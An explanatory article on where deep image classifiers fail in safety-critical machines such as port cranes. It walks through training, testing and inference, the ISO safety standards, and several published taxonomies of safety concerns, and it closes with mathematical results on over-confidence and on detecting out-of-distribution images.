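# Safety concerns in deep image classifiers: sources of failure in training, evaluation and inference

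## How an image classifier is built, tested and used, and what counts as a safety failure

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. In a deep image classifier, the program is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose numerical settings come from example pictures rather than a programmer's rules. People use these networks to sort medical scans, identify road signs and monitor the ground around heavy machinery. A wrong label often does little harm, but it can lead to injury when a doctor or a machine acts on it.

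In his Tampere University dissertation, *Deep Neural Classifiers in Safety-Critical Applications*, Bakhshi Germi (2024) divides a classifier's development and use into three stages. In training, developers fit the network to labelled pictures. In evaluation, they test it before release. In inference, the released network labels new pictures. He traces failures to eight "safety concerns" spread over these stages.

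One of his examples is port cranes, where a network analyses video from several cameras to support the crane's existing collision sensors. A simpler crane is enough to show how a classifier works. It carries containers along a quay, with one camera pointed at the ground ahead. The network gives each frame one of three labels, *person*, *vehicle* or *empty*, and the crane must stop whenever a person is in the frame.

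### Training

The developer starts with a collection of images from the quay, each labelled by hand. A digital image is a grid of numbers. The network passes these numbers through a series of layers, each of which combines its inputs using adjustable weights. The network often has many millions of these weights in total. The last layer produces one raw score per label.

A function called softmax turns the raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. If $z_k$ is the raw score for label $k$, then

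$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose an image of a dock worker produces raw scores of 2.0 for *person*, 0.5 for *vehicle* and 1.0 for *empty*. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 1.65 and 2.72, and dividing each by their sum, 11.76, gives 0.63, 0.14 and 0.23. The classifier returns *person* with a confidence of 0.63. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020) describes the network's task as estimating the probability of each label given the image. This calculation does not guarantee that answers with a confidence of 0.63 are right 63 times in 100, a property called calibration.

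Training also needs a measure of error, the loss. The usual choice is the negative logarithm of the score that the correct label received. For the docker that is −ln 0.63, or about 0.46. Had the correct label been *empty*, the same scores would have cost 1.46. The loss falls to zero as the score of the correct label approaches 1, and it grows without limit as that score approaches 0. With $N$ images $x_i$, labels $y_i$, and $\theta$ for all the weights together, training looks for the weights that minimise the average:

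$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\ln p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Statisticians call this empirical risk minimisation, because it minimises the average loss over the collected images instead of the average over every image the camera might record, which nobody can compute. The standard algorithm, stochastic gradient descent, takes a small batch of images, calculates how to change each weight to lower the loss on that batch, adjusts all the weights slightly in that direction, and repeats.

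A network's architecture is the way its layers fit together. Convolutional networks slide small filters across the image, so that early layers respond to edges and later ones to larger shapes. Vision transformers cut the image into patches and, for each patch, compute how much weight to give every other patch.

### Testing

A network with millions of weights can fit its training images almost perfectly and still do badly on new ones. Developers therefore divide the labelled images into three sets. They use the training set to fit the weights, and the validation set to choose such things as the number of layers and when to stop training. They should use the test set only at the end, to estimate how the classifier will perform in use.

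That estimate depends on how well the developers kept the sets apart. Willers and colleagues at Bosch point out that vehicle cameras record in sequences and pass the same places repeatedly, which fills a dataset with near copies. The problem is worse for a camera on a crane, because the crane works the same quay all day. At ten frames a second, a worker who crosses the picture in six seconds appears in sixty images, wearing the same jacket in each. If the developer shuffles all the frames at random, some of the sixty land in the training set and others in the test set, and the test measures memory more than the ability to recognise people. Dividing the images by day or by crane avoids most of this overlap.

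Test data can also leak more subtly, when developers check the test result, adjust the network and test again. Willers and colleagues count this as optimising on the test data, and it inflates the result even though the network never trains on a test image.

Even when the training and test images are properly separated, statistical theory supports using the test result to estimate performance in the field only if the training images, the test images and the images met in use are independent samples from the same distribution. For example, if all the training and test images were taken in summer, the test result gives no estimate of how the classifier will perform in November.

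### From the camera to the brake

On the working crane, light passes through a lens onto a sensor, which converts it into a frame, a grid of numbers. Software shrinks the frame to the size the network accepts. A processor then runs the network once per frame, with the weights now fixed. A decision rule converts the three scores into a command, and the crane's controller applies the brake. If half a second passes between the light reaching the lens and the brake taking hold, a crane travelling at one metre per second covers half a metre before it begins to slow.

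The decision rule usually gets too little attention, though changing it can change the outcome even when the network stays the same. Suppose that on a wet evening the docker's image produces raw scores of 1.0 for *person*, 0.5 for *vehicle* and 2.0 for *empty*. Softmax converts these to 0.23, 0.14 and 0.63. Under a rule that follows the highest score, the quay is classified as empty and the crane keeps moving. A rule that stops the crane whenever the softmax score for *person* is above 0.20 would have stopped it, but would also cause more unnecessary stops on other evenings.

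### Fault, failure, hazard and risk

Safety engineers use some everyday words in narrow senses. Bakhshi Germi defines a fault as a flaw in a component, and a failure as the inability of a system to do its required job within specified criteria. A cracked lens is a fault, and he also counts flaws in the training data, such as wrong labels, as faults. The crane fails when it does not stop for a person, and a fault can be present for years before that happens. A system is safety-critical if its failure could kill or seriously harm people, or do major damage to property or the environment.

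A hazard is a potential source of harm. ISO (2022), the International Organization for Standardization, ties the word to the behaviour of the complete vehicle in its standard ISO 21448, and the same reading suits a crane: the hazard is the crane rolling on towards somebody, not the wrong label inside the computer. ISO defines risk as a combination of how probable harm is and how severe it would be. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, write this as a product:

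$$\text{risk} = \text{exposure} \times \text{severity}$$

Exposure here means how often the situation arises. A situation that arises once a year and kills someone can carry as much risk as one that arises daily and causes bruises. ISO's target is the absence of "unreasonable" risk rather than zero risk. Risk is unreasonable when society's moral standards make it unacceptable in the given context, so measurement alone cannot determine whether a classifier is safe enough.

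Unlike this product, the training formula accounts for exposure but not severity. Frequent situations have more influence on the average because they supply more of the images. Severity has no influence because the usual loss functions weight every image equally, as Abrecht and colleagues note.

Suppose two networks are tested on the same 10,000 images. The first labels 20 people as *empty*, and the second labels 20 empty scenes as *person*. Both classify every other image correctly, with the same scores, and in each error the correct label receives a score of 0.05, which gives a loss of 3.0. Both networks therefore have an accuracy of 99.8%, and the errors add 20 × 3.0 / 10,000 = 0.006 to the average loss of each. With the first network, the crane drives on towards a person 20 times. With the second, it stops unnecessarily 20 times, which wastes time and may set a hanging load swinging,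 but is much less serious.

The developer can make the sum reflect severity by weighting the images. If every image of a person counts fifty times, the missed people contribute 0.30 and the needless stops still contribute 0.006, so training will do much more to reduce the misses. Abrecht and colleagues mention resampling as an alternative. Showing the network the severe cases more often than they occur has a similar effect.

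One weight per label is still crude, because severity also depends on where the person stands. Willers and colleagues describe a car travelling at 30 kilometres per hour that fails to detect a pedestrian 500 metres away. The miss almost certainly has no effect on safety, yet common metrics count it the same as a miss directly in front of the car. They conclude that such metrics make a system look worse than it is. This is true for distant misses, but if the few misses in a test happen to be close to the vehicle, the same average overstates how well the system performs.

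### The conditions a system is meant for

A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which its developers intend it to work. The Society of Automotive Engineers' definition, quoted by Abrecht and colleagues, includes environment, geography, time of day and the presence or absence of particular traffic and road features. ISO's definition also includes the state of the system, such as its speed and sensor capabilities. For the crane, the domain might be one quay, by day or under floodlights, in rain but not dense fog, at up to one metre per second.

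Such a description uses human terms, but the network receives pixels, and nobody can write down which patterns of pixels make up "rain but not dense fog". Abrecht and colleagues therefore distinguish the distribution of situations in the domain from the distribution of sensor data. For example, an ageing sensor changes the images even if conditions on the quay stay the same.

If a supervisor runs the crane in fog against the manual, that is misuse by ISO's definitions. This does not excuse the developer, because ISO 21448 covers misuse that a developer could reasonably foresee.

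### Broken equipment and equipment that works as built

ISO 26262, one of car makers' two main standards for deciding what they must guard against, deals with functional safety. Its vocabulary, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018), limits the scope to hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) excludes nominal performance, which is how well the equipment does its job when nothing is broken. The standard would cover a snapped camera cable, a memory chip that corrupts one of the network's weights, or a programming error that swaps two labels.

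A crane's image classifier can make a dangerous error even when nothing has malfunctioned. The lens may be clean, the weights unchanged since training, and the code working as its author intended, yet the network labels an image of a crouching man in a dark raincoat *empty*. ISO 21448, the standard on the safety of the intended functionality, covers hazards of this kind. They come from "functional insufficiencies", which are gaps in the specification or limits in what the equipment can do. ISO names machine learning as a technology for which this is particularly important.

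The distinction between faults and functional insufficiencies is partly a convention. ISO acknowledges that a functional insufficiency could count as a systematic fault, meaning a flaw built into the design, but justifies a separate standard because insufficiencies call for different measures. In Bakhshi Germi's broader usage of "fault", the raincoat error may well come from a fault in the training data.

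A person near a machine that fails cannot tell whether it malfunctioned or was inadequate for the task even when working as built. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) describes a hypothetical forklift whose AI-controlled emergency brake does not engage when a colleague steps out from behind some boxes. The forklift keeps no record that would show whether the sensors or the training data were to blame. Developers have to address both possibilities, so ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) extends ISO 26262 to malfunctions of AI systems and ISO 21448 to their insufficiencies.

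Strictly, none of these documents applies to a crane, because all of them are for road vehicles. ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, to road vehicles. According to Bakhshi Germi, IEC 61508 advises against artificial intelligence wherever the required safety integrity level, on a scale of one to four, is two or higher. European Union law treats cranes as machinery. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning among the products that need an outside assessor. A network whose weights stay fixed after release fits that wording less obviously than one that keeps learning.

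The rules are also changing. Ståhl and Romani report that an EU simplification package in May 2026 removed machinery and its AI safety components from the directly applicable high-risk regime of the AI Act, and that the European Commission has until August 2028 to write AI-specific safeguards into machinery law instead. The vocabulary of ISO 21448 is still useful for port machinery, since little of it is specific to road vehicles.

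### How a wrong label becomes an accident

ISO 21448 describes how a weakness in one component can lead to harm. The weakness, called a functional insufficiency, has no effect until a specific circumstance, called a triggering condition, activates it. Suppose the crane's network is poor at distinguishing dark clothing from wet asphalt. The triggering condition could be rain at dusk and a docker in a dark jacket who crouches to free a container lock. The network labels the frame *empty*, which is an output insufficiency in the standard's terms. The controller receives no stop command and the crane keeps moving, which is hazardous behaviour of the whole machine. Harm follows only if the docker is in the crane's path and nobody regains control in time.

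Abrecht and colleagues add a first link to the chain, the safety concern, which they define as the source of the functional insufficiency. In this example, it would be a training set collected in summer that contains no wet-weather clothing. Their paper covers networks that locate objects or label every pixel, and excludes classifiers that give each image a single label. The definition still applies to these classifiers because it does not depend on the form of the output.

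The chain can break at several points. If the controller also halts the crane for vehicles, a docker labelled *vehicle* is a wrong output without consequences. Abrecht and colleagues give a similar example for cars, in which the network mistakes an unfamiliar stop sign for another sign that also requires stopping. A laser scanner beside the camera may register the docker when the network does not, so the hazardous behaviour requires insufficiencies in both. The crane operator may also press the emergency stop, but an operator who has come to rely on the camera may no longer be watching. ISO calls this indirect misuse, which does not cause the hazardous behaviour but makes it harder to control.

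False alarms can lead to the same chain of events. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard.

ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, but Abrecht and colleagues illustrate the model with a deliberate attack in which an adversarial patch, a pattern designed to mislead a network, makes a car miss a stop sign.

Abrecht and colleagues trace errors to their sources because different triggering conditions can produce the same wrong output. A dark jacket in the rain, mud on the lens or a damaged memory chip can each cause a classifier to label a picture of a docker *empty*. More training images would help with the jacket but not with the damaged chip.

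## Expert analysis: the eight safety concerns and other ways of grouping them

Safety standards for ordinary software prescribe methods for finding faults, but many of these methods do not suit a trained network. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) cites an analysis of automotive software safety in which about 40% of the methods did not apply to machine learning. Experts have therefore tried to list what can go wrong. Bakhshi Germi lists eight safety concerns, and other researchers group the problems differently.

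For each of the three stages, he names the components that the result depends on, such as the dataset, the architecture or the camera, and works out what happens when one of them is inadequate. He then reviews published countermeasures, notes their drawbacks and suggests what a developer might do.

| Stage | Safety concern | Cause | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1. Incomplete dataset | The world contains objects and inputs outside the range the developer defined, including deliberate attacks | An ensemble of several networks, whose answers the system combines |
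| Training | 2. Inadequate dataset | The mix of images changes between training and use | Several kinds of sensor, and retraining at regular intervals |
| Training | 3. Insufficient or noisy dataset | Labelling by hand is expensive, and people make mistakes | Labelling in repeated rounds, plus artificial images |
| Training | 4. Ill-matched architecture | Comparing network designs by hand is slow and takes an expert | Automated search for a design, with suitable benchmarks |
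| Evaluation | 5. Imperfect metrics or benchmarks | Accuracy does not capture reliability or uncertainty, and no test covers every situation | Specialised metrics and a risk analysis from outside experts |
| Evaluation | 6. Black-box behaviour | The huge number of weights hides how an input leads to an output | A safety case, which is a structured argument from evidence that the system is safe |
| Inference | 7. Defective hardware | The camera, data link, processor or power supply fails | Components that meet safety standards, spare hardware, monitoring and maintenance |
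| Inference | 8. Harsh environment | Poor light, movement or an obstruction spoils the image although the hardware works | Image processing before or after the network |

### Four conditions and three assumptions

The first three concerns follow from four conditions that an ideal training dataset would meet. The dataset would be complete, with samples from the defined range of inputs and outputs, and adequate, with images that have the same distribution as those the classifier will process in use. It would also be ample, with enough samples to train the network, and clean, with correct labels and no noise. Bakhshi Germi considers it nearly impossible to meet all four conditions in practice and links each violation to a different kind of fault.

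He cites an earlier review for these conditions. *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (Zhang, Liu and Suen, 2020) describes three assumptions, usually unstated, that underlie most recognition systems.

The closed-world assumption is that every image, in training and in use, belongs to one of a fixed set of classes. Suppose a gas cylinder has rolled into the path of the crane. The crane's network has no label for it, but softmax still divides a total of 1 among *person*, *vehicle* and *empty*. If the raw scores are 0.2, 0.1 and 3.0, *empty* receives 0.90. Raw scores of −4.8, −4.9 and −2.0 would give the same result, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Low scores for every label can therefore produce the same confidence as a high score for one. Zhang and colleagues describe such answers as over-confident, since the winning class looks reliable only in comparison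 with the few alternatives.

Their second assumption is that the images are independent of one another and that the training and test images come from the same distribution. Independence lets a developer add up the losses of individual images, as the training formula does. The shared distribution gives reason to hope that a low loss on the training images will carry over to new ones. According to Zhang and colleagues, even a small mismatch between the training and test environments can cause a significant drop in performance.

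The third assumption is that the data are "clean and big", with correct labels and enough images to cover the variations that occur.

Bakhshi Germi's conditions closely match these assumptions. Completeness corresponds to the closed world and adequacy to the shared distribution. He splits the third assumption into ample data and clean data, but combines the two in a single concern, the insufficient or noisy dataset. Insufficient data and noisy labels are different problems, since a developer can have a million images with many wrong labels or two hundred with perfect ones. He connects them through cost, because a small dataset with clean labels is affordable and a large one usually is not.

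None of the four conditions corresponds to independence. This omission matters because near copies of training images in the test set violate independence, and none of the eight concerns covers this problem.

Zhang and colleagues support their grouping by applying it to thirteen earlier studies of robust recognition, published between 1992 and 2018. They assign nearly all of them to one of the three assumptions. The fit is imperfect, as the three studies that deal with outliers are split between two assumptions, with one under the closed world and two under clean and big data.

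The number of concerns has changed too. Bakhshi Germi and his supervisor, Esa Rahtu, first presented the list in a 2022 workshop paper, *A Practical Overview of Safety Concerns and Mitigation Methods*. In the abstract, they promised a "practical and complete" list. The paper has seven concerns because it covers poor light and obstruction under defective hardware. Their workshop slides list nine, with separate entries for metrics, benchmarks and the environment. The dissertation has eight. The subject matter hardly changed between the three versions, so the number depends on the choice of headings.

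### The proposed remedies

The remedies in the table are suggestions, and Bakhshi Germi words them cautiously. His own experiments with countermeasures concern only the first three entries.

Several of the remedies are meant to limit a fault's effects at a later stage, without removing its source. An incomplete dataset is a training concern, for example, but most countermeasures act during inference. An out-of-distribution detector flags images that differ from the training data, so the system can reject them instead of relying on a confident answer. These detectors tend to be conservative, which reduces accuracy. Open-world recognition adds new classes while the system is in use, but it needs a lot of computing power and may make the network worse at the original classes.

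Bakhshi Germi suggests an ensemble whose members differ in architecture or training data. On an unfamiliar image the members may disagree, and the system can then withhold its answer. The ensemble helps only if its members make different mistakes. If all of them were trained on the same summer images, they may all label the docker in the wet raincoat *empty*.

For an inadequate dataset, he suggests combining cameras with other sensors and retraining the network from time to time. In their 2022 paper, he and Rahtu propose storing images collected in operation and using them to replace the less useful parts of the old training set. Willers and colleagues discuss the risk of this approach in more detail. A network that keeps learning inside a vehicle would need continuous checking, with little computing power and almost no supervision. They prefer to send new images to a data centre, train and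 validate a new version of the network there, and replace the old one.

Bakhshi Germi would obtain more clean data by starting with images labelled in several rounds and adding artificial ones, though he concedes that artificial images may not represent the real world perfectly. He says that the cost of a clean dataset grows exponentially with its size, but gives no figures. If a labelling firm charges per image, the cost should grow roughly in proportion to the number of images.

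The remedy for an ill-matched architecture depends on the next concern in the table. An automated search tries many designs and keeps the one with the best score on a validation benchmark. If the benchmark counts a missed dock worker and an unnecessary stop as equal, the search gives no preference to the design that misses fewer people. Better metrics would help. Bakhshi Germi recommends weighting errors by how serious they are, but warns that a badly chosen cost function can prevent training from converging. He and Rahtu also note that companies rarely share good benchmarks with competitors, so each has to build its own unless several fund an outside body to do it.

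Bakhshi Germi thinks black-box behaviour has no adequate solution yet. Heat maps can show which pixels influenced an answer, but he does not think they can verify a network under existing standards. A safety case offers a way to argue for the network's safety from other evidence. In 2022 he and Rahtu described this as a way to "bypass the need for verification/validation for now".

Engineers have dealt with hardware longer than with any of the other concerns. They used cameras, data links, processors and power supplies in safety-critical machines long before they used neural networks there, and they have standards and spare components to rely on. But hardware that meets every standard can still produce a dark or blurred picture.

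Filters that remove noise or sharpen edges can improve such a picture if the developer knows what spoiled it. On a clean picture or one with a different problem, the same filter can erase edges that the network needs. In the 2022 paper, Bakhshi Germi and Rahtu call filtering without that knowledge "almost as dangerous as not utilizing any technique", and they suggest a reject option as a backup. However, the dissertation's summary diagram lists image processing as the only remedy for a harsh environment.

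The diagram pairs each concern with one remedy, which makes it easy to read but hides how much the remedies overlap. Willers and colleagues map nine concerns to ten countermeasures, and the same countermeasure can be listed for several concerns. They list reliable confidence scores for five concerns and testing for four. For incomprehensible behaviour, they list only one countermeasure, methods that give partial insight into the network.

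### Lists for automated driving

Willers and colleagues drew up their nine concerns for perception in automated vehicles:

- training data that represent the real world poorly
- changes in the data over time
- incomprehensible behaviour
- unknown behaviour in rare critical situations
- unreliable confidence scores
- brittleness, which is a large change in output after a small change in input
- poor separation of test and training data
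- dependence on the quality of labels
- metrics that neglect safety

Bakhshi Germi and Rahtu criticised this list as incomplete and some of its goals as vague. Two of its authors, Stephanie Abrecht and Shervin Raafatnia, later revised it with other colleagues at Bosch. Abrecht and colleagues have fourteen concerns in four categories:

| Category | Safety concerns |
|---|---|
| Open-world context | Limits on how fully anyone can specify the operational design domain; insufficient coverage of it; change over time |
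| Data and dataset preparation | Leakage between datasets; poor labels; bias; mismatch between the development data and the data in use |
| Network characteristics | Side effects of choices made in building the model; difficulty of measuring uncertainty; brittleness; incomprehensibility |
| Analysis and evaluation | Gaps between intention, specification and implementation; metrics that neglect safety; unknown behaviour in rare cases |

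Six of the original nine concerns stayed the same. The entry on unrepresentative data became four entries, and the entries on confidence and metrics became broader. Two concerns are new. One covers choices such as the loss function and the architecture, which the earlier list left out because it treated the training process as a black box. The other covers the gaps between what developers want, what they write down and what the trained network does.

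The four categories are partly a way of dividing work, so that safety, data and machine-learning engineers can each see which concerns need their attention. The open world and evaluation problems affect any component of an automated vehicle, whereas the data and network categories are specific to deep learning.

Abrecht and colleagues leave countermeasures out of their list. They argue that a concern such as brittleness applies to many projects, but a countermeasure and the evidence for it are usually specific to one system and one task. Bakhshi Germi includes countermeasures because he wants a list that developers can act on. His table is more useful at the start of a project, but it could lead developers to adopt the remedy listed beside a concern without checking that it suits their system.

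In its 2024 specification on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, ISO keeps its division between malfunctions and functional insufficiencies. It also proposes a causal model of the insufficiencies, which developers can use to derive safety requirements and measures that reduce risk. ISO does not prescribe detailed requirements for every product, because uses of AI vary too widely and the technology is changing too fast.

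Mohseni and colleagues group errors by the relation between the training data and the data in use. Generalisation error is the probability that the network $h$ gives the wrong label to an image drawn from the same distribution $\mathcal{D}$ as the training set:

$$R(h) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[h(x) \neq y\right]$$

Distributional error is the increase in that probability when the images in use come from a different distribution. Adversarial error comes from inputs that somebody has altered to mislead the network. This grouping is useful for measurement, since a developer can estimate generalisation error on ordinary test images and distributional error on images from elsewhere. It is less useful for identifying causes, because wrong labels, too few images of one class and a poor choice of architecture can all raise the generalisation error.

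### Four faults in four lists

The table below classifies the same faults under each list to show more clearly how the lists differ. The classifications follow the examples and definitions in each source.

| Fault | Bakhshi Germi | Willers and colleagues | Abrecht and colleagues | Mohseni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong label in the training set | Insufficient or noisy dataset | Dependence on labelling quality | Poor labels | Generalisation error |
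| An adversarial sticker | Incomplete dataset | Brittleness | Brittleness | Adversarial error |
| Fog | Inadequate dataset or harsh environment | Unrepresentative data or brittleness | Insufficient coverage, mismatch, change over time or brittleness | Distributional error |
| A new type of vehicle | Incomplete or inadequate dataset | Change over time | Change over time | Distributional error |

Researchers mostly agree on how to classify the wrong label but disagree about the sticker, and the sticker's category can influence what a developer does about it. Bakhshi Germi treats attacks as "unknown unknowns" that the training set lacks, which suggests adding examples of attacks, though he warns that attackers keep developing new ones. If the source is the network's brittleness, a developer has more reason to change the network or add a second kind of sensor. Willers and colleagues consider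 stickers especially important for vehicles because an attacker only has to alter the surroundings. Changing the pixels inside the camera system would require breaking into each vehicle.

Whether a new vehicle makes the dataset inadequate or incomplete, in Bakhshi Germi's terms, depends on the label list. Suppose the port buys driverless tractors that have no cab. The crane's network has a *vehicle* label that covers them, so only the appearance of the class has changed, and the dataset is inadequate. If the network had to distinguish *truck* from *forklift* instead, the tractors would have no correct label, and the dataset would be incomplete.

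Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, which many datasets do not include. A network would generally label the rider a pedestrian. A scooter moves faster than a person on foot, so the error may matter when a car has to predict where the rider will be in two seconds.

ISO distinguishes malfunctions, such as a cracked lens, from insufficiencies. This distinction does little to separate these four faults from one another, because none of them involves broken equipment.

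### Where a fault begins and where it shows

A wrong label comes from the person who labels the image or whoever wrote the instructions, and it may go unnoticed until the crane fails to stop. Abrecht and colleagues point out that poor labels affect testing as well as training, and can make a network look better or worse than it is.

Suppose a labelling firm marks every crouching dock worker as *empty*, and 30 of the 1,000 test images show one. Network A learned this mistake from the firm's training labels, but Network B, which was trained on better labels, did not. Neither makes any other errors. A scores 100% on the test even though it misses 30 people, while B misses nobody and scores 97%, so a developer who trusts the test will release A.

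Abrecht and colleagues note that a small amount of error in the training labels may even help a network generalise, especially when the correct label is uncertain. The same errors in a test set make the test result less trustworthy.

Bakhshi Germi's three stages contain different kinds of concern. The training concerns cause wrong answers, while the evaluation concerns mostly explain why nobody notices them. A poor metric, for example, lets a network that overlooks the docker pass, but does not itself make the network overlook him. Willers and colleagues include both kinds in their definition of a safety concern, which is either a direct cause of an insufficiency or a characteristic that makes safety hard to assess. The difference affects what a repair can achieve. With better metrics, the developer would see that network A is dangerous, but the network would still need retraining.

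A replacement camera is also hard to classify. If it renders colours differently, its images no longer resemble the training set, even though the hardware is not defective and the weather has not changed. Abrecht and colleagues would call this a domain mismatch. Bakhshi Germi mentions the effect of different hardware in his introduction to the inference stage, but he also lists hardware among the causes of an inadequate dataset, which belongs to training.

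The same overlap appears with fog, because he lists weather as a cause of inadequate data and also lists the environment separately. One way to separate the two is to ask whether a person could still see the docker in the image. If so, training on foggy images may teach the network to recognise him too. If the fog hides him completely, neither more training images nor a filter will help, and the crane needs another sensor or has to stop. Abrecht and colleagues similarly say that a single type of sensor may never be able to detect some pedestrians behind obstacles. Much real fog falls between these extremes, so the test is clear only for some images.

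Abrecht and colleagues accept overlaps in their list. A countermeasure that deals with the part several entries share does so for all of them, and separate entries can alert engineers to a difference they might otherwise miss. For instance, a developer can control which camera goes on the crane but not which vehicles people invent. This is a good defence of the list as a reminder. It works less well if a company uses the list to count resolved concerns, because the same evidence may count several times. Two teams may also each assume that the other is handling a shared problem such as fog.

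### What the lists leave out

Bakhshi Germi does not list poor specification as a concern, although the problem arises before anyone collects an image. Even a rule that sounds clear, such as "stop for people", leaves a labeller to decide whether to count a driver inside a truck or a hand visible behind a container. Abrecht and colleagues doubt that a complete specification is possible, because the variations in light, clothing and background are practically endless. They add that training also leaves much undecided, since two networks can perform equally well on the training measure and still have different weaknesses that are not obvious.

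Bakhshi Germi's list also omits leakage and unreliable confidence scores. He discusses over-confident errors, but as a consequence of incomplete data or a poor choice of model. Willers and colleagues treat unreliable confidence scores as a separate concern because a system can use the scores to detect when its camera is unreliable, then give more weight to another sensor or begin an emergency manoeuvre. A misleading score can therefore disable a safeguard elsewhere in the machine.

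His list covers hardware more broadly. Abrecht and colleagues assume a system otherwise free of faults, and Mohseni and colleagues leave out how algorithms run on physical equipment. A crane builder relying on either list could overlook that a damaged data link can corrupt the image, a faulty processor can delay the answer, or a power failure can shut the system down. Abrecht and colleagues do include delay as something to measure, since a correct answer that arrives too late can be as harmful as a wrong one.

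Human use gets little attention in any of these lists. Abrecht and colleagues assume that people use the system as intended. Bakhshi Germi's inference stage includes hardware and surroundings but no operator, so his table would omit a crane operator who trusts the camera and stops watching. ISO's 2024 specification covers more of this, with guidance on safe operation and preventing misuse. It also has a chapter on the software tools that developers use to build and train networks, which are another possible source of faults.

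### What an expert list can establish

Expert analysis can show, without accident statistics, that a path exists from a component to a wrong output. Mislabelled dockers in a training set, for instance, could teach a network to miss dockers. A list of such paths gives engineers a shared vocabulary and a starting point for a safety case. According to Abrecht and colleagues, for example, a publicly funded German project on safe AI for automated driving organised its safety argument around the concerns from the 2020 list.

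It is much harder to show that a list of concerns is complete. Bakhshi Germi's division into stages helps him search systematically, but he can find only failures in the components he thought to include. Abrecht and colleagues revised their list after discussions with engineers and safety experts, adding two concerns. Discussions with other experts, such as crane operators or maintenance staff, would probably add more.

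Poor labels and changing data appear in all of the lists, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Bakhshi Germi and Rahtu had read Willers and colleagues, and two people worked on both Bosch lists. Most of the lists also start from the same assumption, that samples are independent and come from one distribution. The evidence would be stronger if four teams had each studied accident records separately and arrived at the same concerns.

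The lists also do not rank their entries. Bakhshi Germi's table gives a noisy dataset and a defective camera one row each, with no estimate of how often either leads to harm. That would depend on the machine and what the network does in it. He writes that a network can replace a conventional safety mechanism, support one, or do a job with no direct influence on safety. A network that schedules maintenance for a mining machine has the last of these roles, and its errors are much less urgent than those of a network that alone decides when a forestry machine must stop. A developer choosing between better labels and a second camera needs data on exposure and severity, which the table does not contain.

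A remedy in the right-hand column also does not show that the risk is acceptable. Willers and colleagues regard it as an open question when a developer has dealt with a concern sufficiently, because many countermeasures produce a score, and often nobody can derive the score at which a network becomes safe. Bakhshi Germi goes too far when he writes that his list, combined with safety arguments, monitoring, contingency plans and explanations, would result in a safe implementation.

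## Mathematical results: what can and cannot be guaranteed

Expert lists show where a classifier might fail. It is sometimes possible to prove mathematically that a certain failure must exist or that a certain label cannot change. Each proof depends on assumptions, which developers have to check against the machine and the deployment site before relying on the proof.

### Confidence far from the training images

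The crane's network was over-confident about the gas cylinder, and over-confidence gets worse for inputs very unlike the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that for many networks, confidence tends to 1 as the input moves further from the training data.

The theorem covers networks that use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions. Within each region, every raw score is a linear function of the pixel values plus a constant.

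Now take an image $x$ and multiply all its pixel values by a growing number $\alpha$, so that the input moves outwards along a ray. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one of them never comes back to it. Since there are only finitely many regions, the ray must eventually stay in one for good. From there on, the raw score for label $k$ is

$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\, v_k \cdot x + a_k$$

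where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed. The gap between the highest score and any other therefore grows in proportion to $\alpha$, apart from a constant. With two labels, the confidence is $1/(1+e^{-\text{gap}})$. A gap of 0.5 gives a confidence of 0.62. If the constant is negligible, going ten times further out raises the gap to 5 and the confidence to 0.993.

The proof requires that no two labels have the same $v_k$ in the region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition for a normally trained network. The proof covers convolutional networks with ReLUs but not vision transformers, whose attention layers are not piecewise linear.

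A common way to reduce over-confidence is to divide all the raw scores by a constant, called the temperature, before applying softmax. A temperature of 10 would bring the 0.993 back to 0.62, but moving the input another ten times further out would cancel the effect. A reject option based on confidence fails for the same reason. Some other classifiers, such as radial basis function networks, avoid the problem. Their scores depend on the distance to the training images and shrink as that distance grows, so an input far from all of them gets almost the same confidence for every label, or about 0.33 each with the crane's three labels.

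Real pixels have a maximum brightness, so the ray soon leaves the range of images that a camera can produce. The theorem therefore shows that over-confidence is possible, but not how often it occurs in use. Hein and colleagues tested whether the effect survives within the valid range. They scaled up random noise until a network was 99.9% confident, then moved every pixel value back into range. Across four networks, trained on handwritten digits, house numbers and two sets of small photographs, between 98.7% and 99.9% of the resulting pictures still received confidence above 95%. Special training on noise cut this share to 3.4% or less for three of the networks, but only to 50.2% for the one trained on house numbers. None of these percentages applies to gas cylinders, because a working crane camera does not record random noise.

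### Learning to recognise the unfamiliar

An out-of-distribution detector must learn to recognise unfamiliar images from familiar ones alone. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues asked when this is possible, and they gave a fuller answer in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024).

Detection of unfamiliar images is learnable if some algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the lowest achievable error as the training set grows, for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar images under consideration. If the combinations are unrestricted, no such algorithm exists. One obstacle is overlap. When the same picture can come from either source, the best answer depends on how common each source is, which cannot be learned from the familiar images.

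Ruling out overlap between familiar and unfamiliar images does not guarantee that detection can be learned either, because a finite training set leaves gaps between its images, and the unfamiliar images may lie in any of them. For detectors built from fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues prove that detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the number of possible images is finite.

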